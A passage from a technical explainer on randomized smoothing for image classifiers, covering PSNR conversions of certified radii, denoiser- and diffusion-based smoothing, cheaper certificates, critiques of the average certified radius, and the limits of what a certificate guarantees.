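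### A noise sweep for one picture

The base classifier's noise tolerance at a picture can be measured by raising the noise until the label no longer holds:

1. Record the label that *f* gives the clean picture, and choose a survival threshold, such as 95%.
2. Start with weak noise, classify 1,000 noisy copies and count how many keep the label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the true share that keeps it, as CERTIFY does.
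4. If the bound reaches the threshold, lower the PSNR by 2 dB and repeat with fresh noise.
5. At the first failure, stop and report the PSNR of the last level that passed, along with the threshold.

Suppose 968 of the 1,000 copies keep the label at 14 dB (σ ≈ 0.20) and 955 keep it at 12 dB (σ ≈ 0.25). Both observed shares are above 95%, but their lower bounds at 95% confidence are about 95.7% and 94.3%, so only the first level passes and the result is 14 dB. Because the sweep stops at the first failure, it has at most a 5% chance of reporting a level where the true share is below the threshold, no matter how many levels it tests.

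The closest published example is in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026). They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and, at each step, used repeated random draws to estimate an upper limit that the network's prediction error would stay below with 95% probability. They call the plot of this limit against σ a robustness curve. It shows the size of the error rather than whether the predicted label stays the same. They also multiplied the noise in each input feature by that feature's standard deviation in the data, so the formula for $\text{PSNR}_{\text{noise}}$ does not apply directly to their σ.

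Equal steps in σ are very unequal in decibels. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the PSNR by 6 dB, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.00 lowers the PSNR by less than 0.1 dB. The noise levels in a sweep reported in decibels should therefore be evenly spaced in decibels.

The result depends heavily on the survival threshold. If the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance *D* from the picture, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability Φ(*D*/σ), so the survival share falls to a threshold τ when σ = *D*/Φ⁻¹(τ). Raising τ from 90% to 99% therefore raises the reported PSNR by 5.2 dB for the same picture and classifier. A threshold of 50% would not work, because a single flat boundary always leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the original side. The sweep would stop only when 1,000 copies were too few to show that majority, so the result would depend on the number of copies.

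A very low PSNR can also be misleading. Under heavy noise, a network may give nearly every picture the same label, so a picture that already had that label would pass at every noise level, even after the noise had hidden its content.

### The ImageNet results in decibels

The table converts three of the ImageNet results from the previous section. Each row pairs a radius with the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

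| Noise level σ | PSNR of the noise | Certified radius | PSNR at that radius | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.0 dB | 0.5 | 57.8 dB | 45.8 dB |
| 0.50 | 6.0 dB | 1.0 | 51.8 dB | 45.8 dB |
| 1.00 | 0.0 dB | 3.0 | 42.2 dB | 42.2 dB |

In the middle row, the base classifier has to label pictures at 6 dB, where the noise is far stronger than any ordinary compression damage. The certificate covers only perturbations above 51.8 dB, which are fainter than the damage in most compressed photographs. The noise has an ℓ2 length of about 194 and the certified radius is 1.0, so they differ by a factor of about 194, or about 46 dB.

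Most of this gap comes from the number of dimensions. The noise's length is spread over all 150,528 of them, so it typically moves the picture by only σ = 0.5 towards or away from any one flat boundary, while an adversary can direct the whole perturbation at that boundary.

In the two-class form of the certificate, *R* = σΦ⁻¹($p_A$), where $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that get the top label. Subtracting one PSNR from the other gives

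$$\text{PSNR}_R - \text{PSNR}_{\text{noise}} = 10\log_{10} d - 20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The noise level cancels out. The first term is 51.8 dB for any ImageNet picture. The second is 6.0 dB when *R* is twice σ, which requires $p_A$ ≈ 0.977. A better base classifier raises $p_A$, but this narrows the gap only slightly. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, CERTIFY's radius is only 3.81σ and the gap is still 40.2 dB, so a large gap does not mean the network is poor.

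The factor of √*d* that Fawzi and colleagues proved for random directions equals the first term, 10 log₁₀ *d*, when expressed in decibels. They tested the more general factor √(*d*/*m*), which applies to an adversary restricted to a random subspace of *m* dimensions. For each of four networks, they searched for the shortest successful perturbation of 1,000 pictures, with and without the restriction, and compared the ratio of the two lengths with the prediction.

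With 1% of the dimensions, the predicted gap is 20 dB. The measured ratio averaged 1.04 times the prediction for two ImageNet networks and 1.10 times for a small CIFAR-10 network, which are errors of about 0.3 and 0.8 dB. The networks' boundaries therefore seem nearly flat at the relevant distances.

These measurements stop at 1% of the dimensions. For a single random direction, the theorem's constants allow a much wider range, because it can run almost parallel to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues used three different perturbations to change the label of a cauliflower photograph to "artichoke". The random noise was clearly visible, but the perturbation from a random subspace of only ten dimensions was much harder to see.

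The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error, so the table may overstate the gap between the noise and the true worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked the σ = 0.25 classifier, they found errors within twice the certified radius for 53% of the pictures. For those pictures, the table overstates the gap by at most 6 dB.

### The same radius on smaller pictures

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 corresponds to a PSNR of 51.8 dB on ImageNet but 34.9 dB on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images have 49 times as many values over which to spread the same total change. For the PSNR to be the same on both datasets, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm must be seven times as large on ImageNet.

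Converting radii to PSNR can reverse a comparison between datasets. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified more of the ImageNet pictures (49%) than of the CIFAR-10 pictures (43%). On CIFAR-10, that radius corresponds to 40.9 dB. The ImageNet radius with the same PSNR is 3.5, where certified accuracy is at most the 12% they found at 3.0. CIFAR-10 is far ahead at equal PSNR, though it has only ten classes to tell apart. Comparing at equal ℓ2 radius suits an adversary with a fixed total change, while comparing at equal PSNR suits one with a fixed average change per value.

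### Different changes with the same PSNR

Once *d* is fixed, the ℓ2 size determines PSNR, so reporting both adds no information. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) computed both for attacks on medical images, all resized to 224×224 pixels. Across 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and size limit, the two measures ranked the perturbations in exactly opposite order (rank correlation −1.0000), as the formula requires.

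Curl and colleagues also found that the attacks' success rate hardly changed as the size limit rose from 2 to 32 grey levels, a range of 24 dB. This is weak evidence about noise tolerance, because they used networks trained on ImageNet without further training on the medical pictures and counted every picture misclassified after the attack as a success. The networks may have misclassified many of those pictures even without the attack.

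PSNR depends only on the total squared change, not on how that change is distributed. Changing one ImageNet pixel value by 255 grey levels gives a PSNR of 51.8 dB. So does changing about 1,000 values by 8 levels each, or all 150,528 values by two thirds of a level. The first change appears as a single dot of extreme colour, and the last is too small for an 8-bit file to store.

The distribution across pixels matters for random noise too. On MNIST, Levene and Harris varied the probability that noise would reach any given pixel. Their limit on the network's error doubled at σ ≈ 0.15 when noise reached every pixel, and at σ ≈ 0.46 when it reached only a quarter of them. The second σ was about three times the first, but it would have been only twice as large if the mean squared change were all that mattered. The network therefore tolerated about 3.6 dB more noise when the noise was concentrated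 in fewer pixels.

Perturbations of equal size can also differ in how easy they are to detect. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 images and passed the results to two detectors. Two of the perturbed images had ℓ2 sizes of 10.717 and 10.728, both about 14.3 dB, yet both detectors flagged one and missed the other. Size is still informative, since a model given only the ℓ2 size predicted each detector's answer with an accuracy of about 0.83 over the whole set of images.

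### PSNR and what people see

PSNR is a poor guide to how visible a change is. *Image Thresholding* (2026) attributes this to PSNR penalising all pixel errors equally and ignoring a picture's structure. The survey *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) lists several assumptions behind MSE. Rearranging the pixels of the original and altered pictures in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged, even though the picture becomes unrecognisable. The MSE also ignores whether each change makes a pixel lighter or darker, and it is the same whichever picture the change is added to. A faint pattern can be obvious on a clear sky and invisible in grass, yet have the same PSNR in both places.

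Tran and colleagues' attack chooses a different norm for each pixel. They avoid ℓ2 distance as a measure of visibility because it applies a single norm to the whole picture. PSNR, which they report alongside measures of structure and learned similarity, has the same limitation because it is a rescaled ℓ2 distance. Visibility also depends on resolution. In their examples, large changes to scattered pixels are obvious in CIFAR pictures and much less visible in the higher-resolution ImageNet pictures.

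Replacing PSNR with a learned quality score creates a different problem, because an adversary can attack the score itself. Kuznetsov and colleagues did this to VMAF, which the video industry uses to estimate how good a picture looks to people. High-quality pictures normally score about 85 to 95. They raised one picture's score to 134 using a perturbation at 40 dB, with the usual cap of 100 switched off. PSNR is cruder, but it changes only when the size of the perturbation changes.

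### Clipping

Gaussian noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1, where an image file cannot store them. Clipping these values back into range, which CERTIFY does not do, shrinks the changes and raises the PSNR by an amount that depends on the picture. The following values use the mean squared change after clipping.

| Noise level σ | Without clipping | Clipped, all-black picture | Clipped, mid-grey picture |
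|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.0 dB | 15.1 dB | 12.4 dB |
| 0.50 | 6.0 dB | 9.4 dB | 8.9 dB |
| 1.00 | 0.0 dB | 5.9 dB | 7.3 dB |

Clipping also puts a lower limit on the PSNR. As σ grows, each clipped value ends up at 0 or 1 with almost equal probability, so the PSNR levels off at 3.0 dB for a black picture and 6.0 dB for a mid-grey one. Researchers who clip the noisy copies in a sweep should therefore compute the PSNR from the clipped pictures, or report σ and state that they clipped the copies.

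The smoothing certificate stays valid when noisy inputs are clipped, because the theorem holds for any base classifier and clipping can count as the first step of *f*. The σ in the radius formula is still the noise level before clipping.

### Averages and infinite values

One picture is weak evidence about a classifier, but the average PSNR over many pictures depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose one picture tolerates noise up to σ = 0.1 and another up to σ = 1.0, which correspond to 20 dB and 0 dB. The average of the decibel values is 10 dB. Averaging the squared errors first gives (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505, or 3.0 dB. Averaging the two noise levels gives 0.55, or 5.2 dB.

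Both of the first two methods are in use. *Collaborative Texture Filtering* (2025), a computer-graphics paper, averages the squared errors over a sequence of pictures before taking the logarithm. Other researchers average the decibel values. *On the computation of PSNR for a set of images or video* shows that this is the same as using the geometric mean of the squared errors. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so averaging decibels gives an equal or higher PSNR. A higher PSNR means less noise, so this method can make a classifier look less tolerant. The squared-error average depends mostly on the few pictures that tolerate the most noise, so it can be high even when many pictures tolerate little.

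Certified radii are also difficult to average in decibels. A picture that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on usually counts as having a radius of zero, so its MSE is zero and its PSNR is infinite. Even one such picture makes the average PSNR infinite, and for Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 classifier, 33% of the ImageNet pictures are of this kind.

Some researchers cap PSNR to avoid infinite values. *Improving spatial domain based image formation through compressed sensing* (2020) assigns a fixed maximum whenever the MSE is below one squared grey level. For 8-bit images, the maximum would be 48.1 dB, which corresponds to a radius of 1.52 on ImageNet. Radii of 0.5 and 1.0 would then have the same PSNR as a radius of zero.

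The median PSNR and certified accuracy avoid this problem. The median is finite as long as more than half of the pictures have a radius above zero. Certified accuracy converts without loss because it is the share of pictures whose radius reaches a threshold. For the σ = 0.50 classifier, a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0 becomes 37% at 51.8 dB.

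## Certificates from pretrained models and denoisers

Cohen and colleagues trained a new network on noisy images for each noise level they used. Most existing classifiers have had no such training, and smoothing them directly gives poor certificates. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet images and could certify only 4% of the test images at a radius of 0.5. They then put a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, in front of the same classifier and could certify 33%.

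Denoised smoothing has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Pass the noisy copy through the denoiser.
3. Classify the cleaned copy with the pretrained network.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and count the labels, as in CERTIFY.

The 2019 theorem holds for any function that maps a noisy image to a label, including a denoiser *D* followed by a classifier *h*. The base classifier is then *f*(*z*) = *h*(*D*(*z*)), and the radius formula stays the same.

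The proof uses only the distribution of the noisy copies and the share of them that get the top label. If an adversary adds δ to the picture *x*, the denoiser receives *x* + δ + ε, where ε is the smoothing noise, so the noisy copies are still Gaussian but centred on *x* + δ. The certificate holds even if the denoiser leaves δ in place or works badly, though a bad denoiser lowers $p_A$ and so shrinks the radius. Earlier defences relied on denoisers to remove the adversarial perturbation, and stronger attacks soon broke them.

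The noise must be added before denoising. In the reverse order, the certified radius would be around the denoised picture, and a small change to the original could move the denoised picture much further than that radius.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two training goals. One was the usual goal of minimising the mean squared error between the denoised picture and the original. The other, which they call stability, was to make the classifier give both pictures the same label. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, stability training gave the higher certified accuracy. It requires the classifier's gradients, which customers of a commercial image-recognition service do not have. For that case, the researchers trained the denoiser against substitute networks and reached 31% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, well below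 the 52% they list for a network trained on noise.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Two years later, freely available diffusion models provided better denoisers. These models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so they are trained to denoise images at many noise levels. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without training either.

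The only technical problem was to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to the picture and leaves the picture's own brightness alone. A diffusion model expects a picture that has faded as the noise has grown:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here *t* is the step in the noising process, and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* grows. Dividing by √α_t gives the original picture plus noise of standard deviation √((1 − α_t)/α_t). The two kinds of noise therefore match at the step where

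$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so σ must be doubled before it goes into this formula. For σ = 0.5, the doubled value is 1, which gives α_t = 0.5. The procedure adds the noise, multiplies the noisy image by √0.5, denoises it with the diffusion model set to the matching timestep, and classifies the result.

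Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. Normal picture generation runs it hundreds of times and adds a little fresh noise after each step. This produces sharper pictures, but the model adds some detail that wasn't in the original and may belong to another class. A single pass gives a blurry picture that is more faithful to the original. The extra noise seems to be the main problem with repeated steps, because a sampler that takes many steps without adding any did better than a single pass. With σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, this sampler raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

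Another way to limit the damage is to denoise each noisy copy several times and take a vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that increasing the number of votes from one to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Voting increases the top label's share on pictures that the classifier already gets right most of the time, which enlarges their radii, but it does not help with pictures that the classifier usually gets wrong.

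On 1,000 ImageNet test images, the single-pass diffusion method certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, where the best earlier result was 57%. It certified 54.3% at radius 1.0, 29.5% at 2.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. It had no advantage at large radii, where an ensemble of networks trained for smoothing had already certified 30.4% at radius 2.0 and 23.4% at 3.0.

Part of the improvement came from training the denoiser on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on restricted sets of noise levels and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5. With a model trained only at σ = 0.5, like the 2020 denoisers, accuracy was 60.1%. Training at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together raised it to 68.1%, and training on the standard full range raised it to 72.3%.

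The classifier, BEiT, also mattered. It has 305 million weights and was trained on more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with a smaller classifier that labels 81% of clean images correctly, compared with 89% for BEiT. Certified accuracy fell to 61.0% at radius 0.5, 41.4% at 1.0 and 21.2% at 2.0.

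### Errors in the estimated noise

A diffusion model denoises by estimating the noise and subtracting it. If ε is the real noise, scaled to standard deviation 1, and ε̂ is the estimate, the classifier receives

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon})$$

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows from the diffusion equations that the classifier sees the original picture plus a leftover error, which would vanish only if the denoiser's estimate were perfect. A classifier trained on clean photographs has not learned to ignore errors of this kind. The researchers denoised 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at different noise levels and found that the distance from the original rose steadily with σ, both in ℓ2 and on a learned measure of visual similarity. The certificates stay valid, but the classifier makes more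 mistakes and $p_A$ falls.

Carlini and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures can raise its certified accuracy. For a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune on harder cases. They draw random noise, shift each noise value in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised picture, and train the classifier on the result. The fast gradient sign method uses the same step, but applies it to the picture instead of the smoothing noise.

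On ImageNet, the new fine-tuning certified 74% of 100 test images at radius 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, compared with 68% and 59% for ordinary fine-tuning. At 2.0 the figures were 40% and 39%, a difference of only one image. On CIFAR-10, with 500 test images, the new fine-tuning certified 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, compared with 57.0% and 42.8%.

The CIFAR-10 baseline at radius 1.0 is surprisingly high. Carlini and colleagues reported at most 36.4% for their fine-tuned classifiers at that radius, on the full test set of 10,000 images. Some of the 46.6% may therefore come from the choice of test images or other training details. The 3.8-point gain over the baseline in the same experiment is better evidence for the method.

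### The highest certified accuracies on ImageNet

Lei and colleagues certify pictures without a separate denoiser. They first train one network to give similar representations to versions of the same picture at neighbouring noise levels, and different representations to different pictures. They then fine-tune it with class labels at each noise level. Each noisy copy needs only one pass through this network, so certification is much faster. Their largest network took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies. The diffusion method took 3 minutes 52 seconds for 10,000 copies, and a version with several denoising steps and five votes per copy took 52 minutes.

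The table gives each method's best certified accuracy at three radii. As with the 2019 results, percentages in the same row can come from different noise levels.

| Method | Test pictures | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1.0 | *r* = 2.0 | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | No |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | Yes |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | No |
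| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | Possibly |

The highest published figures appear to be 74%, 64% and 40%. With 100 pictures, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, and none of the three leads over the next-best method is clearly larger than sampling error. The best firmer estimates are 71.1% and 54.3% at the two smaller radii, with extra training pictures, and 32.6% at 2.0, without them. The last row is marked "possibly" because the classifier was BEiT-v2, only some versions of which were trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

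### A different noise level for each picture

All of these methods fix σ in advance, although the σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image. If σ were chosen separately for each image, the theorem would not apply, because it compares the votes on *x* and *x* + δ under the same noise, and an adversary's δ could change the chosen σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate survives if the choice of σ is constant near the picture. Suppose the program picks the same σ everywhere within a distance $R_\sigma$ of *x*, and the usual theorem with that σ gives a radius $R_c$. A perturbation shorter than both leaves σ unchanged, and with σ unchanged it cannot change the label. The certified radius is therefore

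$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c)$$

Smoothing can also be used to find $R_\sigma$. Sun and colleagues train a second network to classify pictures by their best noise level, with labels such as 0.5 and 1.0. They smooth this network with a fixed noise level and run CERTIFY on it to get $R_\sigma$. Then they run CERTIFY on the picture classifier to get $R_c$. Each run has a failure probability of 0.0005, so the chance that either fails is at most 0.001. Using 0.0005 instead of 0.001 for each run lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ with 10,000 unanimous copies.

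After fine-tuning, the dual method certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 1.0 without fine-tuning certified fewer at both radii (32.2% and 4.9%), while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more at radius 0.5 (49.5%) but none at radius 2.0. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image with the dual method, compared with 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ.

The ImageNet results are less favourable. "Multiscale" in the table is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

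| Noise level | *r* = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0, which equal 4.8 and 7.0 percentage points. Without any fine-tuning, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5. The dual method is useful mainly to someone who wants one classifier for the whole range of radii and does not know in advance which radius matters.

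### Certificates with fewer passes through the network

Running a network 10,000 times or more for every image is too slow for many uses. Two proposals from 2026 reduce the number of runs, but each loses part of the original guarantee.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy copies with a calculation. They run the network once on the clean picture and approximate its response to noise by a straight line. If φ(*x*) is the output of all the layers but the last, and *J* is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixel values, the approximation is

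$$\phi(x+\varepsilon) \approx \phi(x) + J\varepsilon$$

Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the picture leads to Gaussian class scores, whose mean and spread follow from a formula. The spread also accounts for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. A second formula, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of class probabilities. The method draws many such lists, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that share and puts the bound into the usual radius formula. Each draw takes almost no computing. Lin and colleagues report that the computing needed per picture fell nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

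The theorem requires a lower bound on the share of real noisy copies that get the top label, but the Clopper–Pearson bound here applies to the share of Dirichlet draws. It accounts for sampling error in the draws, but not for differences between the approximation and the network. Those differences could be large, because a straight-line approximation is accurate only for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.25 moves an ImageNet picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 97. Suppose a network's output is constant close to the picture but wrong further out, where most noisy copies land. All the derivatives at the picture are zero, so the approximation shows no effect from the noise and can produce a large radius, although most real copies would get the wrong label. The authors give a theoretical justification for their certificate, but its radius is reliable only to the extent that the approximation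 is accurate.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee openly. They treat a certificate as a yes-or-no decision about whether to trust a label at a fixed radius *r*. A cheap test, or proxy, makes the decision after one pass through the network. A simple proxy would approve the label whenever the network's highest score is above a threshold λ. Sometimes it approves a label that the adversary has changed, and the guarantee limits how often this happens:

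$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the perturbation changed the label and the proxy approved it}\big) \le \alpha$$

The α here is a tolerance that the user picks, such as 5%, and not CERTIFY's failure probability.

To set λ, the researchers use a calibration set of clean pictures from the same source as the future ones. They raise λ until false approvals are rare enough on noisy copies of these pictures. Since future pictures may be perturbed, the limit in calibration has to be stricter than α. For Gaussian noise, one version of the method sets it at

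$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With α = 0.05, *r* = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 2.7%. After a small correction for the size of the calibration set, a set of 1,000 pictures may contain at most 26 false approvals.

At these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 passes per picture certified 70.1% of the labels, correct or not. The proxy approved 56.1% with 51 passes, 50 of them to find the label by majority vote. The measured error rate was 2.3%. Running the proxy first, then ordinary smoothing on the pictures it rejected, approved 72.4% of the labels and took 829 passes on average.

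The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future pictures, whereas CERTIFY's failure probability of 0.001 applies to each picture separately, however unusual. Under a marginal limit of 5%, the proxy can fail on every picture of a rare class if it fails rarely enough on the others. The 5% is also a share of all pictures, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, an adversary could have changed up to about 9% of the approved labels. The limit is an average over possible calibration sets as well, and an unlucky set can lead to a higher rate. The radius *r* = 0.14 is small, less than a third of the smallest one in the ImageNet comparisons above.

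### The full curve and the average radius

Certified accuracy depends on the radius, so a complete report gives it as a curve over all radii. Many researchers prefer a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean radius over all test pictures, where a wrong label or an abstention counts as zero. A picture with a radius of 0.8 counts towards certified accuracy at every *r* up to 0.8, so it adds 0.8 to the total. The ACR is therefore the area under the curve:

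$$\text{ACR} = \int_0^\infty (\text{certified accuracy at } r)\, dr$$

Very different curves can have the same area. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the average has misled the field. They start with a classifier that returns the same class for every picture. Its predictions on all noisy copies of a picture agree, so its certified radius is limited only by the number of copies. Because it is right on every picture of that class, enough copies can make its average certified radius (ACR) arbitrarily large.

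Their example compares this constant classifier with a useful one at σ = 1, on a test set with two classes of equal size. The constant classifier gets half of the pictures right with unanimous votes, while the useful one gets them all right with 90% of the votes.

| Noisy copies per picture | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
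| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The first three rows are from the paper, and the last follows from the radius formula. The order of the classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows, and then the constant classifier stays ahead. The curves are much more informative. With 100,000 copies, the useful classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% up to a radius of 1.26 and zero beyond that. The constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% up to a radius of 3.81.

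The average certified radius (ACR) favours easy pictures because the radius σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) rises steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, while raising it from 0 to only 0.49 adds nothing.

To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that exploits it. They trained on noisy pictures as Cohen and colleagues had, but after a while they discarded the pictures that the network found hard, and they trained more often on those with large radii. They also searched for noise that would fool the network on the easy pictures. The resulting classifiers had the highest ACR of all the methods they compared on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, the curves of the two training methods cross:

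| Training | ACR | *r* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Easy pictures favoured | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The average certified radius (ACR) rose by a third while the share of correctly classified images fell by nine percentage points. Published training methods have the same effect to a lesser degree, producing more images with $p_A$ near 1 and more with $p_A$ near 0 than ordinary noise training does. Of ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the base classifier and claimed a new best result, seven based the claim on the ACR alone.

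The authors acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real, and someone who expects large perturbations might reasonably choose the second classifier in the table, but the ACR hides that choice. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels or, where the number of noisy copies may vary, the distribution of $p_A$ over the test pictures. If one classifier has at least as many pictures as another above every value of $p_A$ from 0.5 to 1, it is better at any number of copies. The best-at-each-radius curve combines results from several classifiers, but a user can deploy only one at a time.

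## What a certified radius leaves unmeasured

Suppose a website uses a smoothed classifier to label pictures that strangers upload. For one picture, CERTIFY returns the label "gibbon" and a radius of 1.0. The site's owner can then be 99.9% confident that no perturbation shorter than 1.0 would change the label, but the certificate does not establish whether the picture shows a gibbon or whether the uploader had already perturbed a picture of a panda.

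A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Researchers usually describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that is equivalent only if the current label is correct. A researcher can check the label on a test set, but a website's owner cannot check it for an uploaded picture. An adversarial picture can have a certificate of its own, and the nearest input with a different label may then be one that the classifier gets right. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "detection without distinction".

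This argument is correct, since the theorem uses only the votes around the picture that arrives. But the certificate is still useful for an upload, because it rules out every attack inside its ball. Suppose the uploader could change a picture by at most 0.5, and the uploaded picture has a radius of 1.0. The original then lies inside the ball, so *g* gives it the same label. If the label "gibbon" is wrong, *g* would have been wrong about the original too.

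When the attacker's limit is known and the certified radius exceeds it, the attacker cannot change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, so they go too far in concluding that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. Their objection is much stronger when the limit is unknown, as it is for most uploads from strangers.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the radius knows where no successful perturbation exists and can start searching further out, so they recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model. Knowing the radius may save an attacker some work, but the attacker still cannot succeed inside the ball, because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the network can also run CERTIFY anyway.

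Their broadest worry is that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions. They present no data on how users understand certificates and rely partly on a comparison with differential privacy, where researchers have studied users' expectations. They agree that partial protection still improves security, but think researchers present it in a way that is likely to mislead.

The guarantee applies only to *g*. If the website certifies *g* but labels pictures with a single pass through *f* to save time, those labels have no guarantee. Even if *f* returns "gibbon" on 99% of the noisy copies, under the theorem it could still return another label on the picture itself or on one that differs by a single grey level.

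### An ℓ2 radius in grey levels

A certificate in one norm gives a smaller guarantee against an attacker whose limit is in another. If an attacker changes all *d* values by the same amount *a*, the ℓ2 size is *a*√*d*. An ℓ2 radius *R* therefore covers every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_\infty < \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A common ℓ∞ test lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 grey levels, or 8/255. The table compares this limit with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0.

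| Dataset | √*d* | ℓ∞ guarantee from *R* = 1.0 | ℓ2 size of a full 8/255 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 388 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0, but even that radius covers a change of only about two grey levels if every value in the image changes. With 100,000 noisy copies, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 12.2 would therefore require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

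An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so an attacker using one cannot change a pixel value by two thirds of a level. A radius of 1.0 covers any one-level change to fewer than 65,025 pixel values, about 43% of those in an ImageNet picture, but not a one-level change to all of them.

When a certificate is converted from one norm to another, a smaller guarantee remains, so Cullen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that an attacker who can switch norms can negate a certificate. A perturbation outside the smaller guarantee may or may not change the label.

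### Why a different kind of noise does not help

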